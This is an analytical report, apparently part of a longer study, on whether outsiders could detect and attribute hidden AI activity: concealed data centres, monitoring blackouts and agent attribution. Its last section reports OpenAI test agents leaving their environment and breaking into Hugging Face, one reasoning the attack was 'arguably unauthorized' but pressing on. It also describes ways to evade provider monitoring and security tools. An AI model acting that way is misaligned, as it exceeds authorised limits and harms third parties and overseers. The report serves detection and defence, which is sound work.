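The 10,000 figure is based on one analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence of a firm limit, because a program that found half of all small sites would still miss four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a greater effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies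 may have better methods than public researchers.

Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they would not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. An operator could make a data centre harder to find by generating power on site to avoid the utility's meters, or by putting the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors might expose an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching.

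Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, they found that heat sensors would probably miss a submerged data centre except in shallow, calm water. But building one requires pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, and there are only about 60 such ships in the world. Large training runs also need constant hands-on repairs.

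### What a container could run

A hundred H100-equivalents are far too few to train a leading AI model in a reasonable time, but running a finished model takes much less computing power. Anyone can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it without the developer's knowledge.

The number of copies depends first on memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each, a copy takes up about 671 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a copy needs at least nine chips. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold a copy and leave room for the data it is working on. At 16 chips per copy, 100 chips can hold six copies. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters and would also fit on 16 chips, with less room to spare.

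Each copy can work on many tasks at once. DeepSeek reported in March 2025 that its eight-chip servers each produced about 14,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and that a typical user received 20 to 22 a second. That is about 700 users at once per server, so 100 chips at the same rate could serve nearly 9,000. A small site would serve fewer users per chip, because DeepSeek spread the work over 144 chips at a time and used other servers to read the users' requests.

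A container could therefore hold about six copies of a large open-weight model and probably run at least several hundred AI agents at once, perhaps a few thousand. This estimate is rough, because newer models may need more memory or produce more tokens per chip, but it suggests that an operation too small for satellites to recognise could still do a great deal of work.

### Heat and light from orbit

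Thermal cameras might seem a good way to find a building that gives off so much heat. Their usefulness depends on how large an area each pixel covers. If a site uses power *P* and a pixel is *w* metres wide, the heat averaged over the pixel is

*P* / *w*².

Some weather satellites measure heat in pixels about 750 m wide, while the thermal cameras on the US Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 m wide. In the last column below, we assume, for illustration, that a tenth of the site's heat radiates from its roof and the surrounding ground.

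| Site | Pixel width | Heat per square metre | Apparent warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 750 m | 18 watts | 0.3°C |
| 10 MW | 100 m | 1,000 watts | 15°C |
| 0.1 MW | 750 m | 0.18 watts | 0.003°C |
| 0.1 MW | 100 m | 10 watts | 0.2°C |

A thermal camera shows less warming than a data centre's total heat output would suggest because it measures radiation from surfaces. Fans blow most of the heat away as warm air, which gives off little radiation at the wavelengths these cameras use. Cooling towers also evaporate water, and the vapour carries heat away without warming the roof. The share that leaves as radiation depends on the cooling design, which an outsider usually wouldn't know.

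Midday sun in Sudan delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and a dark roof can be more than 10°C hotter than pale sand nearby, so a difference of 0.3°C would be lost in the background variation. The 10 MW site might be detectable in a 100 m pixel, but a container would not.

Sharper cameras reduce the averaging. The British company SatVu, which launched its HotSat-2 satellite in March 2026, sells thermal images with 3.5 m pixels, in which a large rooftop chiller fills at least one pixel. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale. According to the company, hot chillers and transformers in the image show which parts of the site are running. This is good evidence that the camera can monitor a large mine, but SatVu already knew where the mine was. A mine or data centre in a shipping container would be harder to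 identify, because a container is about 2.4 m wide, narrower than one of these pixels, and its air conditioner might look much like a bakery's.

Night-light sensors cover far more ground. The best-known ones fly on US weather satellites and record the whole world every night in pixels about 750 m wide. But they detect light, which computer chips don't give off, so a mine with no outside lighting would look dark. A wedding hall with a generator could be the brightest point in its district.

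An analyst could use night lights to find neighbourhoods that still have electricity and then order sharp thermal images of a few of them. The images would show hot equipment but not whether it was cooling computers, a meat store or a hospital.

### How police find cryptocurrency mines

Illegal mines are the best available test of these methods because they use a lot of power, their operators try to hide them, and governments have strong reasons to find them. CoinGeek reported that Iranian officials estimated the country had more than 427,000 mining machines, 95 per cent of them illegal, using over 1,400 MW. That is about 3.3 kW per machine, which gives a rough way to compare the sizes of mines elsewhere.

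| Case | What police found | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2023 | An estimated 100,000 machines; 50 Chinese nationals arrested | Not reported |
| Benghazi, Libya, April 2024 | More than 1,000 machines | Not reported |
| Zliten, Libya, November 2025 | A mine inside a steel factory | Not reported |
| Iran, 2021 | Machines in homes and mosques | Intelligence officers and paid tip-offs |
| Puebla, Mexico, September 2026 | 1,032 machines | Power use, noise and a remote location |
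| Puebla, Mexico, November 2026 | 100 graphics cards and 50 mining units | Thermal drones |

Most of the Libyan cases come from The New Arab's *Libya cracks down on illegal bitcoin mining amid rapid sector growth* (2025). At 3.3 kW each, the 100,000 machines would have used about 330 MW, more than 30 times the 10 MW limit. The New Arab's *Libya says arrests 50 Chinese in crackdown on crypto mining* describes a video on the Facebook page of the Tripoli prosecutor's office that showed windowless structures with dozens of industrial fans. Epoch AI's analysts look for this kind of equipment. If the count is roughly right, the buildings were probably visible in sharp satellite images, but no public account reports that they were found by satellite.

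The machine count from that raid is doubtful. One estimate puts all mining in Libya at 0.855 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 98 MW, less than a third of what those machines would have used. Mining may have grown since the estimate, many of the machines may have been older models or switched off, or the authorities may have exaggerated. Libyan officials have blamed mining for wasting 1,000 MW or more. Yousef notes in *Blame It on the Bitcoin* that the government has an interest in blaming miners for blackouts that began long before bitcoin. Officials may also have reasons not to look for mines, since some analysts have traced mining to buildings that house government offices.

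A Tripoli lawyer told The New Arab that most Libyan cryptocurrency mines are in fortified compounds where concrete masks their heat. Thick walls could make a building's surface look cooler, but the heat still has to escape through vents or fans. The steel factory in Zliten is a better example of concealment, because observers would expect heavy machinery, heat and a large power supply there.

Iran relied heavily on informers to find unlicensed cryptocurrency mines. Fortune (2021) reported that about 85 per cent of mining there was unlicensed and that the government had enlisted spies to find it. The state power company offered 200 million rials, about $873, for a tip-off, and CoinGeek describes reports from the public as one of the government's main sources. Neighbours can hear the fans of a mine in a mosque's basement, which satellite photographs would not show.

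In Mexico, the September site drew power illegally from a hydroelectric complex in the mountains of Puebla. Unomásuno's *Desmantelan en Puebla una granja de criptomonedas conectada ilegalmente a una presa* (2026) quotes the state's security chief as saying that mining uses a lot of energy and is so noisy that operators choose remote places, and that this had alerted the police. Early reports mentioned 300 machines, but the later count was 1,032. The site was the fourth such mine the authorities had found in the region since early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mexican cartel's crypto farm seized in mountain raid*.

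Investigators then flew drones with thermal cameras over the area and found another mine about 4 km away. Aristegui Noticias' *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en la Sierra Norte de Puebla* (2026) reports that the mine had a satellite link and, according to local media, an unmetered connection to the grid. Thermal cameras can therefore find a small site at close range once someone has narrowed the search. The area within 4 km of a known site is about 50 square kilometres, while Darfur covers nearly 500,000.

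Malaysia has found small mines in much larger numbers. Its police and national electricity company seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). That is about 25 machines per raid, which together use roughly 80 kW, about as much as 100 H100-equivalents. So a government can find thousands of sites that are too small for satellites to recognise.

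Malaysia's campaign targets miners who bypass their meters or tap power lines. A utility can detect such theft by comparing the electricity it sends into a neighbourhood with the total on the customers' meters. If it supplies 1,000 kW and the meters record 850 kW, the missing 150 kW is being lost in old cables, missed by faulty meters or stolen. Technicians can then measure the current street by street until they reach the building. A miner who pays the full bill would escape this check, though the utility might notice the size of the bill.

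None of the reports on these four countries describes a mine first found by satellite. This is moderately strong evidence that satellites add little to an ordinary police search. It is not conclusive, because the Libyan reports don't explain what led police to the sites, and a government might conceal its use of a spy satellite. The record also leaves out mines that nobody has found.

### Searching where nobody reads the meters

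Collapse removes the methods that worked best in these cases. In Khartoum, soldiers spliced their own connections into the grid, and a utility in such a city can't treat missing electricity as a sign of anything unusual. Residents who hear fans behind a wall may have no police station to call, or may fear the armed group that owns the building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using satellite and infrared images to verify AI treaties, especially in combination with inspections of suspect sites, but inspectors can't easily visit a warehouse in Nyala.

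In satellite images of a city without mains electricity, a building that stays lit and hot all night stands out much more than it would in Kuala Lumpur. A new row of cooling units in a district that has been empty since 2023 would also deserve attention. But many other sites run on generators, including hospitals, phone masts, military bases, cold stores and gold-processing plants. An analyst might find the few dozen sites that have power and still be unable to tell which one contains computers.

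Fuel deliveries could help identify a large site. A diesel generator burns about 0.27 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so 10 MW of computing needs about 65,000 litres a day, or roughly two large tanker trucks. Repeated satellite images might show the trucks or the storage tanks. A 100 kW container needs about 650 litres a day, which a small truck could deliver once or twice a week along with fuel for other customers.

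Solar power would avoid the deliveries but take up more space. To run 100 kW day and night in Sudan, an operator would need batteries and about 2,500 square metres of panels, a square 50 m on each side. A satellite could easily see the panels, but they might be powering a farm's irrigation pumps or a clinic.

The cost of power also limits what the mining cases can show about Sudan. Electricity from Libya's subsidised grid costs as little as $0.004 per kilowatt-hour. The diesel needed to generate the same amount would cost about $0.27, assuming a price of $1 a litre, which is nearly 70 times as much. Miners therefore have good reason to prefer a country with a weak government and a working grid to one where the grid has failed. Someone running AI agents for fraud or espionage might earn enough to pay for diesel, so a lack of mines in Darfur would not show that nobody was running AI there.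 The operator could also rent computers abroad and leave nothing in Darfur for a satellite to find.

Searching the whole region would be expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of Darfur once would cost over $7 million at the lowest price. Analysts would then have to check every town for equipment that many ordinary buildings also have. A search makes more sense if a witness, a shipping record or an intercepted message first points to a particular town.

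For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have few factories to watch. But tracking has to begin before the chips disappear. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work, and a container data centre needs only 100. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which anyone can buy in a shop and use to run smaller AI models.

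## How outside observers lose their access

Analysts can search Darfur for graves or cooling units only if someone sells or gives them satellite images. For much of 2026, journalists and researchers struggled to get recent images of Iran, Gaza or the Persian Gulf, although satellites were still photographing those places. In 2025, famine analysts and war-crimes researchers lost US funding at short notice. Social media companies had already closed tools that investigators relied on.

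### Four months without Planet's images

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf states. In the first week, newsrooms used satellite images, many from Planet, to report things that the Pentagon had not. According to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), CNN published a picture of a smoking operations centre in Kuwait before the Pentagon gave details of the drone strike there, which had killed six American service members. Images also helped reporters show that the United States had probably hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, where Iran says 175 people died.

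Planet then restricted access in three steps:

- 6 March. It held back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. Customers normally received images within a few hours, according to Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*.
- 9 March. It extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) gives this date for the notice to customers, though other outlets date the change a day or two later.
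- 4 April. It announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those it had taken since 9 March. It would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to do this voluntarily. Vantor, the other large American supplier, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Under its own policies, Vantor has restricted images of US bases for years, and during a conflict it can also decide who may order new images or buy old ones of areas where allied forces are operating.

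American law lets the government order a company to withhold images, a power called shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. In 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. It had even more influence in 2026, because governments' military and intelligence agencies had become Planet's main customers. They supplied $94.2 million of the company's roughly $127 million in quarterly revenue reported in June, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). A formal order would have had to cover the "smallest area" for the "shortest period necessary", but a voluntary request has no such limits.

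The restrictions kept images of the war from the public, but governments and companies could still get them. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, told investors that the company's core customers still received images of the region "straight away", and that the concern was publication.

Access began to return in early July, after nearly four months. InternetUA's *Супутник показав ступінь пошкодження військових і ядерних об’єктів Ірану* (2026) relays a BBC report that Planet had restored images of nearly 800 places in Iran. Кенер's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026), an Israeli report in Russian, says that about 250,000 images were restored.

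But some limits remained. On 6 October the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the areas for which it could not deliver sharp images had "shrunk significantly". In November the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in the New York Times about restrictions that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a summary of their article, says access to Planet's imagery has been only partially restored.

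### Working without recent images

The open-source investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the blackout removed independent evidence from the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still disagree about what happened. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a delay mainly makes his team less certain early on. Investigators can still use old images to work out where a video was filmed, but not to check whether a building was standing yesterday.

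Reporters told CJR that they had dropped stories about weapons, troop positions and damage to US equipment. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, lists other tasks that became harder, including identifying the type of building a strike had destroyed and assessing the safety of refugee camps.

Planet's notices did not name Sudan, but a 14-day delay there would have slowed the El Fasher investigation. The Yale lab would have received its images of 27 October 2025 on 10 November. If the lab had needed a current image for its warning of 26 September, British diplomats would have received the warning around 10 October, about two weeks before the city fell instead of a month.

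Investigators found some substitutes during the Iran war. The Washington Post took images that Iran had published to advertise successful strikes and compared them with older Planet images and free European ones. Its reporters identified 217 damaged structures and 11 damaged pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. The comparison is good evidence against wholesale fabrication, because an invented burned hangar would probably have conflicted with the European images. But the European images are too coarse to confirm a small hole in a roof. Iran also chose what to publish, so its images can't show how often its missiles missed.

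Other newsrooms bought sharp images from the European company Airbus for a few hundred dollars each, or went to resellers that offer images from Asian and South American providers. Free images from the EU's Copernicus programme showed destroyed towns in southern Lebanon, tankers off Iran's main oil terminal and a suspected oil spill. Bellingcat used the programme's radar data to map damage across Iran and the Gulf.

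Chinese images were also available, including pictures of US military activity that the company MizarVision published during the war. In May the United States sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran, which probably makes American newsrooms reluctant to buy from them.

### The security argument

Recent images can help an attacker find troops and aircraft, or check whether a missile hit its target before firing another. According to Militarnyi, US officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran had used commercial images to choose targets. If they were right, publishing the images could have led to deaths, whereas most news stories can be published later.

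Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts some restriction, but told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem. He guessed that the delay became indefinite because of embarrassment about what the images had revealed. Two weeks is probably enough for aircraft and soldiers, which move. It is less clear that two weeks is enough for a damaged radar, since an attacker might still want to know a month later whether it works. Lair's suspicion is reasonable, since the images had shown more damage to US bases than the administration acknowledged, but the timing fits both embarrassment and concern about targeting.

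A stronger objection is that Iran had other suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that once American companies stopped, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. Iran also had its own satellite images. CJR reported in May that there was no evidence that Iran had used an American company's images, though any such evidence might be secret. The restrictions may have made targeting slower or more expensive, but they probably didn't prevent it.

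The US government may soon have more control over satellite companies that hold government contracts. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate them.

### Delays to free images

Copernicus normally publishes images from its Sentinel satellites within hours. In *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, Williams (2026) found a 24-hour delay in four zones. The delays began in 2025 for the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. They began on 28 March 2026 for the eastern Mediterranean zone, which includes all of Gaza and part of the West Bank, and on 15 July for the Gulf of Oman.

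Officials publicly announced only the last of these. The United States had asked for it in May, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The EU withdrew the decision from the record two weeks after publishing it, but Williams found that the delay continued. In November the European Commission acknowledged "restrictive measures" without confirming where they applied, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026). Researchers could detect the hidden delays only by comparing the time each image was taken with the time it appeared online.

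A day's delay matters much more for tracking ships than for detecting burned villages. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* suggests that the 2025 delay may have been meant to deny Yemen's Houthis accurate ship positions, which soon go out of date. The damage to a burned village is still visible a day later. If a satellite passes every five days, an analyst already waits an average of 2.5 days for the first image after a fire, and the delay raises that to 3.5 days.

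The US Landsat programme is the main alternative to Sentinel, but its future is uncertain. CJR reports that the Trump administration has defunded the next mission and told NASA to study whether commercial providers could take it over.

### Monitors that lost their funding

The US State Department launched the Conflict Observatory in 2022 to document war crimes in Ukraine and later extended it to Sudan. It paid for much of the Yale lab's early work on both wars. The lab turned down further money for Sudan in January 2024, so later cuts did not interrupt its monitoring of El Fasher. In early 2025, the Trump administration ended US funding for the lab's research on Ukrainian children taken to Russia. Members of Congress feared that the evidence had been lost, but the State Department said it was safe and briefly restored funding so the lab could hand it over.

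FEWS NET, the famine warning service, got nearly all its money from the US government. It went offline in late January 2025, after the administration froze foreign aid, and returned around the middle of the year. Its public forecasts for Sudan stopped while the siege of El Fasher was tightening. The IPC continued to classify hunger, but without FEWS NET, aid agencies lacked a second team of analysts who might have disagreed with it.

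Internet monitors have also faced funding losses. In March 2025 the US Agency for Global Media cancelled its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for measuring and avoiding censorship. It reversed the decision after the fund sued. In 2020 Shadowserver, which sends warnings to CERTs around the world, lost its main sponsor, the network equipment company Cisco. It had only a few months to move its servers out of Cisco's building, and donations from other companies and individuals kept it running.

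Shadowserver still works and FEWS NET came back, so these cases don't show that every monitor is about to close. But a threatened project may lose experienced staff even if its funding returns, and a few months is a long interruption during a siege.

### Closed platform data

Researchers once had much better tools for studying social media in bulk. Meta's CrowdTangle let journalists and academics search public posts on Facebook and Instagram and see which were spreading fastest. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds a lot of data, but researchers have to apply for access and most commercial newsrooms don't qualify.

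X, then called Twitter, ended most free access to its data in 2023. Approved academics could previously collect 10 million posts a month without charge. The new $100-a-month plan allowed 10,000, and plans for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

Investigators can still view a public account and save a video. Their larger loss is the full count of public posts, which gave them a baseline. By counting every public post that mentioned El Fasher, a researcher could see whether a silent week was unusual, or whether a rumour had started with a few coordinated accounts. Searching by hand finds only the posts that the platform's search function returns.

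European law may restore access to some of this data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give qualifying researchers access, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. But the requirement covers research into risks within the EU, so a study of killings in Darfur might not qualify.

### Physical limits and withdrawn access

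Roofs and clouds block an optical satellite's view whoever owns the satellite, but analysts can predict such gaps and allow for them.

Decisions to withdraw access are harder to allow for, because they often come when the evidence matters most to someone powerful. Planet's images of Iran became unavailable during a war in which they had contradicted official accounts. An analyst who treated the missing weeks as a random sample could easily underestimate the damage.

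Withheld images can be released later. Planet's satellites kept working during the blackout, and SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) describes the restored archive as a chance to study what armies did in that time. Cloud cover, however, leaves permanent gaps in the archive. Lost funding can also leave permanent gaps, since nobody can measure now what children in a camp weighed six months ago.

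| Channel | Limit that permission can't remove | Who can withdraw it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp commercial images | Roofs and cloud | The company, often under government pressure | Airbus and Asian suppliers, at a price |
| Free public images | Coarse pixels, days between passes | The EU or the US government | Each other's satellites, in part |
| Social media posts | Events that nobody filmed | The platform | Searching by hand, saved copies |
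| Famine analysis | Few physical limits, but besieged towns exclude survey teams | Donors | The IPC, which relies on much of the same evidence |
| Outage monitoring | Phones that ignore pings | Funders, or the owner of a network telescope | Cloudflare and Google, which could also stop publishing |
| Infection reports | Malware that contacts no monitored server | Sponsors and security companies | Other companies, if they have customers there |
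| UN expert panels | Few physical limits, but experts need witnesses and records | The Security Council | A group of governments, as after the veto that ended the North Korea panel |

The substitutes work better for events that leave large, lasting traces. If Planet and Vantor both refused to sell images of Darfur, Sentinel could still show a burned village and Airbus might photograph a suspected grave. But nobody else offers daily pictures of almost all land, so analysts would find it much harder to establish which day the village burned. They would also miss more events they had no reason to look for.

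Several channels also depend on the US government, whose agencies are major customers of Planet and Vantor, run Landsat, publish NASA's fire detections and fund FEWS NET. If three monitors each have a 10 per cent chance of losing access in a given year, the chance that all three lose it is 0.1 per cent if the risks are independent, but 10 per cent if the same government decision would cut them all off.

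## Could outsiders tell that an AI was the actor

An observer with every image, post and traffic count might still know only that something had happened. Finding out whether an AI caused it involves five separate questions:

1. Is something wrong? This is the verification step that any anomaly needs.
2. Is software doing it? A program that tries 10,000 passwords overnight is plainly not a person typing, but it isn't an AI either.
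3. Is the software an AI agent? A conventional program repeats the steps someone wrote for it. An agent reads the result of each action and decides what to try next.
4. Is any person directing it? Someone may have chosen its target this morning, set it a goal last month and stopped watching, or lost control of it.
5. Which model is it, and where does it run?

Observers may answer these questions in a different order. Police who seize a server, for example, might identify the model on it before they know whether anyone was giving it orders. The hardest question is usually whether a person is in charge, because an investigator has to rule out instructions sent by a route nobody was watching. The dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya stalled on the same question, since wreckage can't show who selected a target.

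### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best real test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been measuring how well its models could attack computers, and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents left their test environment to look for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might hold. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's own timeline, in which the recovered record of the agents' actions runs from 9 to 13 July.

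Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without knowing any of this. Its security system uses a language model to separate likely attacks from thousands of harmless alerts, and several alerts together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an "autonomous agent framework" and described more than 17,000 logged events. The company had told the police, but it did not know who was responsible or which model the agents used. It could not say whether the model was a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight one with no restrictions.

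The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face differed from a human attacker in volume and persistence, not in technique. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* acknowledges that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. But the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and kept returning to earlier leads. They worked from a series of short-lived computers, and each time they lost one they rebuilt their tools and continued. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly judges the methods ordinary and the autonomy new, and advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human".

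The case for an agent was strong because the actions were varied and depended on what had happened before. Hugging Face had also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer the agents had been using, which few victims of an attack manage to do. Speed alone would have been weak evidence. The 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours average one every 22 seconds. A simple script can go much faster, and a team of people working in shifts might come close.

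OpenAI found the connection four days after the disclosure. OpenAI's technical report says the company first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI staff investigated the test agents after an internal alert but saw no link to the break-in. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

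The server name alone would not have been enough, since an intruder could have broken into OpenAI first and attacked from there. The matching credentials were stronger evidence, and OpenAI's records of its own agents removed the remaining doubt.

| Question | Who answered it | Public answer (2026) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something wrong? | Hugging Face | 16 July | Several alerts that fitted together |
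| Is software doing it? | Hugging Face | 16 July | Thousands of actions from short-lived computers |
| Is it an AI agent? | Hugging Face | 16 July | Varied actions that adapted to failure, and recovered logs |
| Is any person directing it? | OpenAI | 21 July, with details on 26 August | The agents' messages and written reasoning |
| Which model, and where? | OpenAI | 21 July, with details on 26 August | Matching credentials and OpenAI's own records |

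OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI could establish this because it had kept the agents' messages to one another and their written reasoning. One agent told the others to wait while it prepared the next step. Another reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", but that it still needed a solution to its task.

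These records also showed how many agents there were. Hugging Face's disclosure had described an agent system but not its size. Investigators from OpenAI and two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

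OpenAI's staff had given the agents a task, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or supervised the attack, which makes this a good example of undirected AI. Anyone who had to name a culprit between 16 and 20 July would probably have suggested a criminal gang or a foreign government. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

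### A campaign with people in charge

People ran a spying campaign ten months earlier that could have looked much the same to its victims. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its coding agent to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and warning victims.

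Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its peak it made several requests a second, faster than a person could type. It read far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was searching stolen files rather than writing explanations for a reader.

Human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, the AI worked for 2 to 6 hours, and an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to steal.

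Those minutes matter a great deal for attribution, but the victims could hardly have seen them. An operator who reads a summary and types "go ahead" does so on a computer the victim can't access. The victim's logs might show a pause, but an agent can pause for many other reasons. Anthropic knew that people were in charge because their instructions had passed through its service.

In both cases, the decisive evidence was in logs kept by the victim or by the company that ran the model. An analyst with satellite images, traffic counts and news reports would have learned of either attack only when a company announced it.

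AI providers also have an incomplete view: Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, and the account holder may not be the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who relied on the key's ownership to identify the attacker would have wrongly blamed the company it was stolen from.

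The provider may also lose the ability to monitor a system it helped build. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believed he was working with the state intelligence service and banned his account. But the finished system ran on local models on its owners' premises, so the ban didn't affect it.

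### Why agents are hard to detect

In a May 2026 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues expect three difficulties in telling whether an AI was the actor.

Agents can change their behaviour faster than defenders can learn to recognise it. Security software commonly looks for previously seen files, addresses or patterns of behaviour. In 2025, Google's analysts described malware that used a language model to rewrite its code every hour. Anthropic later found suspected Russian spies whose AI agents tested their malware against security products and, if it was detected, rebuilt it until it no longer was.

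An attacker can also divide a job among models from several companies, so that each company sees a task that looks harmless, such as checking whether a password works. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers split the writing of malicious code between two models and succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when they used a single model. If one of the models is open-weight and runs on the attacker's own machine, no provider sees that part of the job.

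The third difficulty is scale. Skilled attackers have been scarce, so defenders could reserve their best staff for sophisticated attacks. If agents can run hundreds of such attacks at once, those staff will have too many to investigate.

The study lists six questions that defenders need to answer, which differ somewhat from the five above. Two of them are whether an agent is acting within its authorised limits and whether its behaviour is malicious. Those questions make sense for a company that has to pick out the bad agents among its own. In Nyala, there may be nobody to set an agent's limits. An AI that quietly rents a warehouse and sells translation services might also harm no one, at least at first, so a search for malicious behaviour would miss it.

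### Proposals, and what they need

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend combining several methods, since none is likely to be enough alone. They reason partly that an agent that fails will try again, which gives defenders another chance to catch it. If defenders detect 2 per cent of attempts, an agent that makes 50 independent attempts has a 36 per cent chance of escaping notice. If they detect 5 per cent, its chance falls to 8 per cent. A small improvement in detection can therefore help a lot, but only in places that someone is monitoring.

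| Proposal | How it works | In a country with few sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | An agent presents a credential that is hard to forge when it deals with critical infrastructure | Little use locally, but foreign companies could require one |
| Decoys | Honeypots designed to attract AI attackers | Useful, because the decoys can be anywhere |
| AI sorting of alerts | A model picks out the alerts that deserve attention | Little use without alerts to sort |
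| Common alert format | AI companies report misuse in a standard way | Useful if the agent relies on a commercial model |
| Shared exchange | AI and cloud companies pool signs of hostile agents | Useful if the agent buys services abroad |

Identifiers would mainly help to clear honest agents. A bank that knows which of its visitors are registered agents can check the others more closely. An undirected AI would presumably have no valid credential unless it had stolen one, but a person using a browser wouldn't have one either. In Sudan, where many of the operators who might check credentials have stopped working, a missing credential would be almost no evidence that the actor was an AI.

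Decoys have the advantage of needing no equipment in the attacker's country. A decoy in Frankfurt can record an attack that comes from an address in Khartoum. It might also contain a hidden instruction that a language model would follow and a person would never see, which would help show that the visitor was an AI, but not whether someone had sent it. An agent that never attacks strangers' computers would have no reason to touch a decoy.

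If Hugging Face had listed the server name on a shared exchange on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it up to four days sooner. Listing the credentials would have helped less, because OpenAI did not find its agents' copies until 20 July and then needed only to ask. An exchange helps once each participant has noticed its own part of the evidence.

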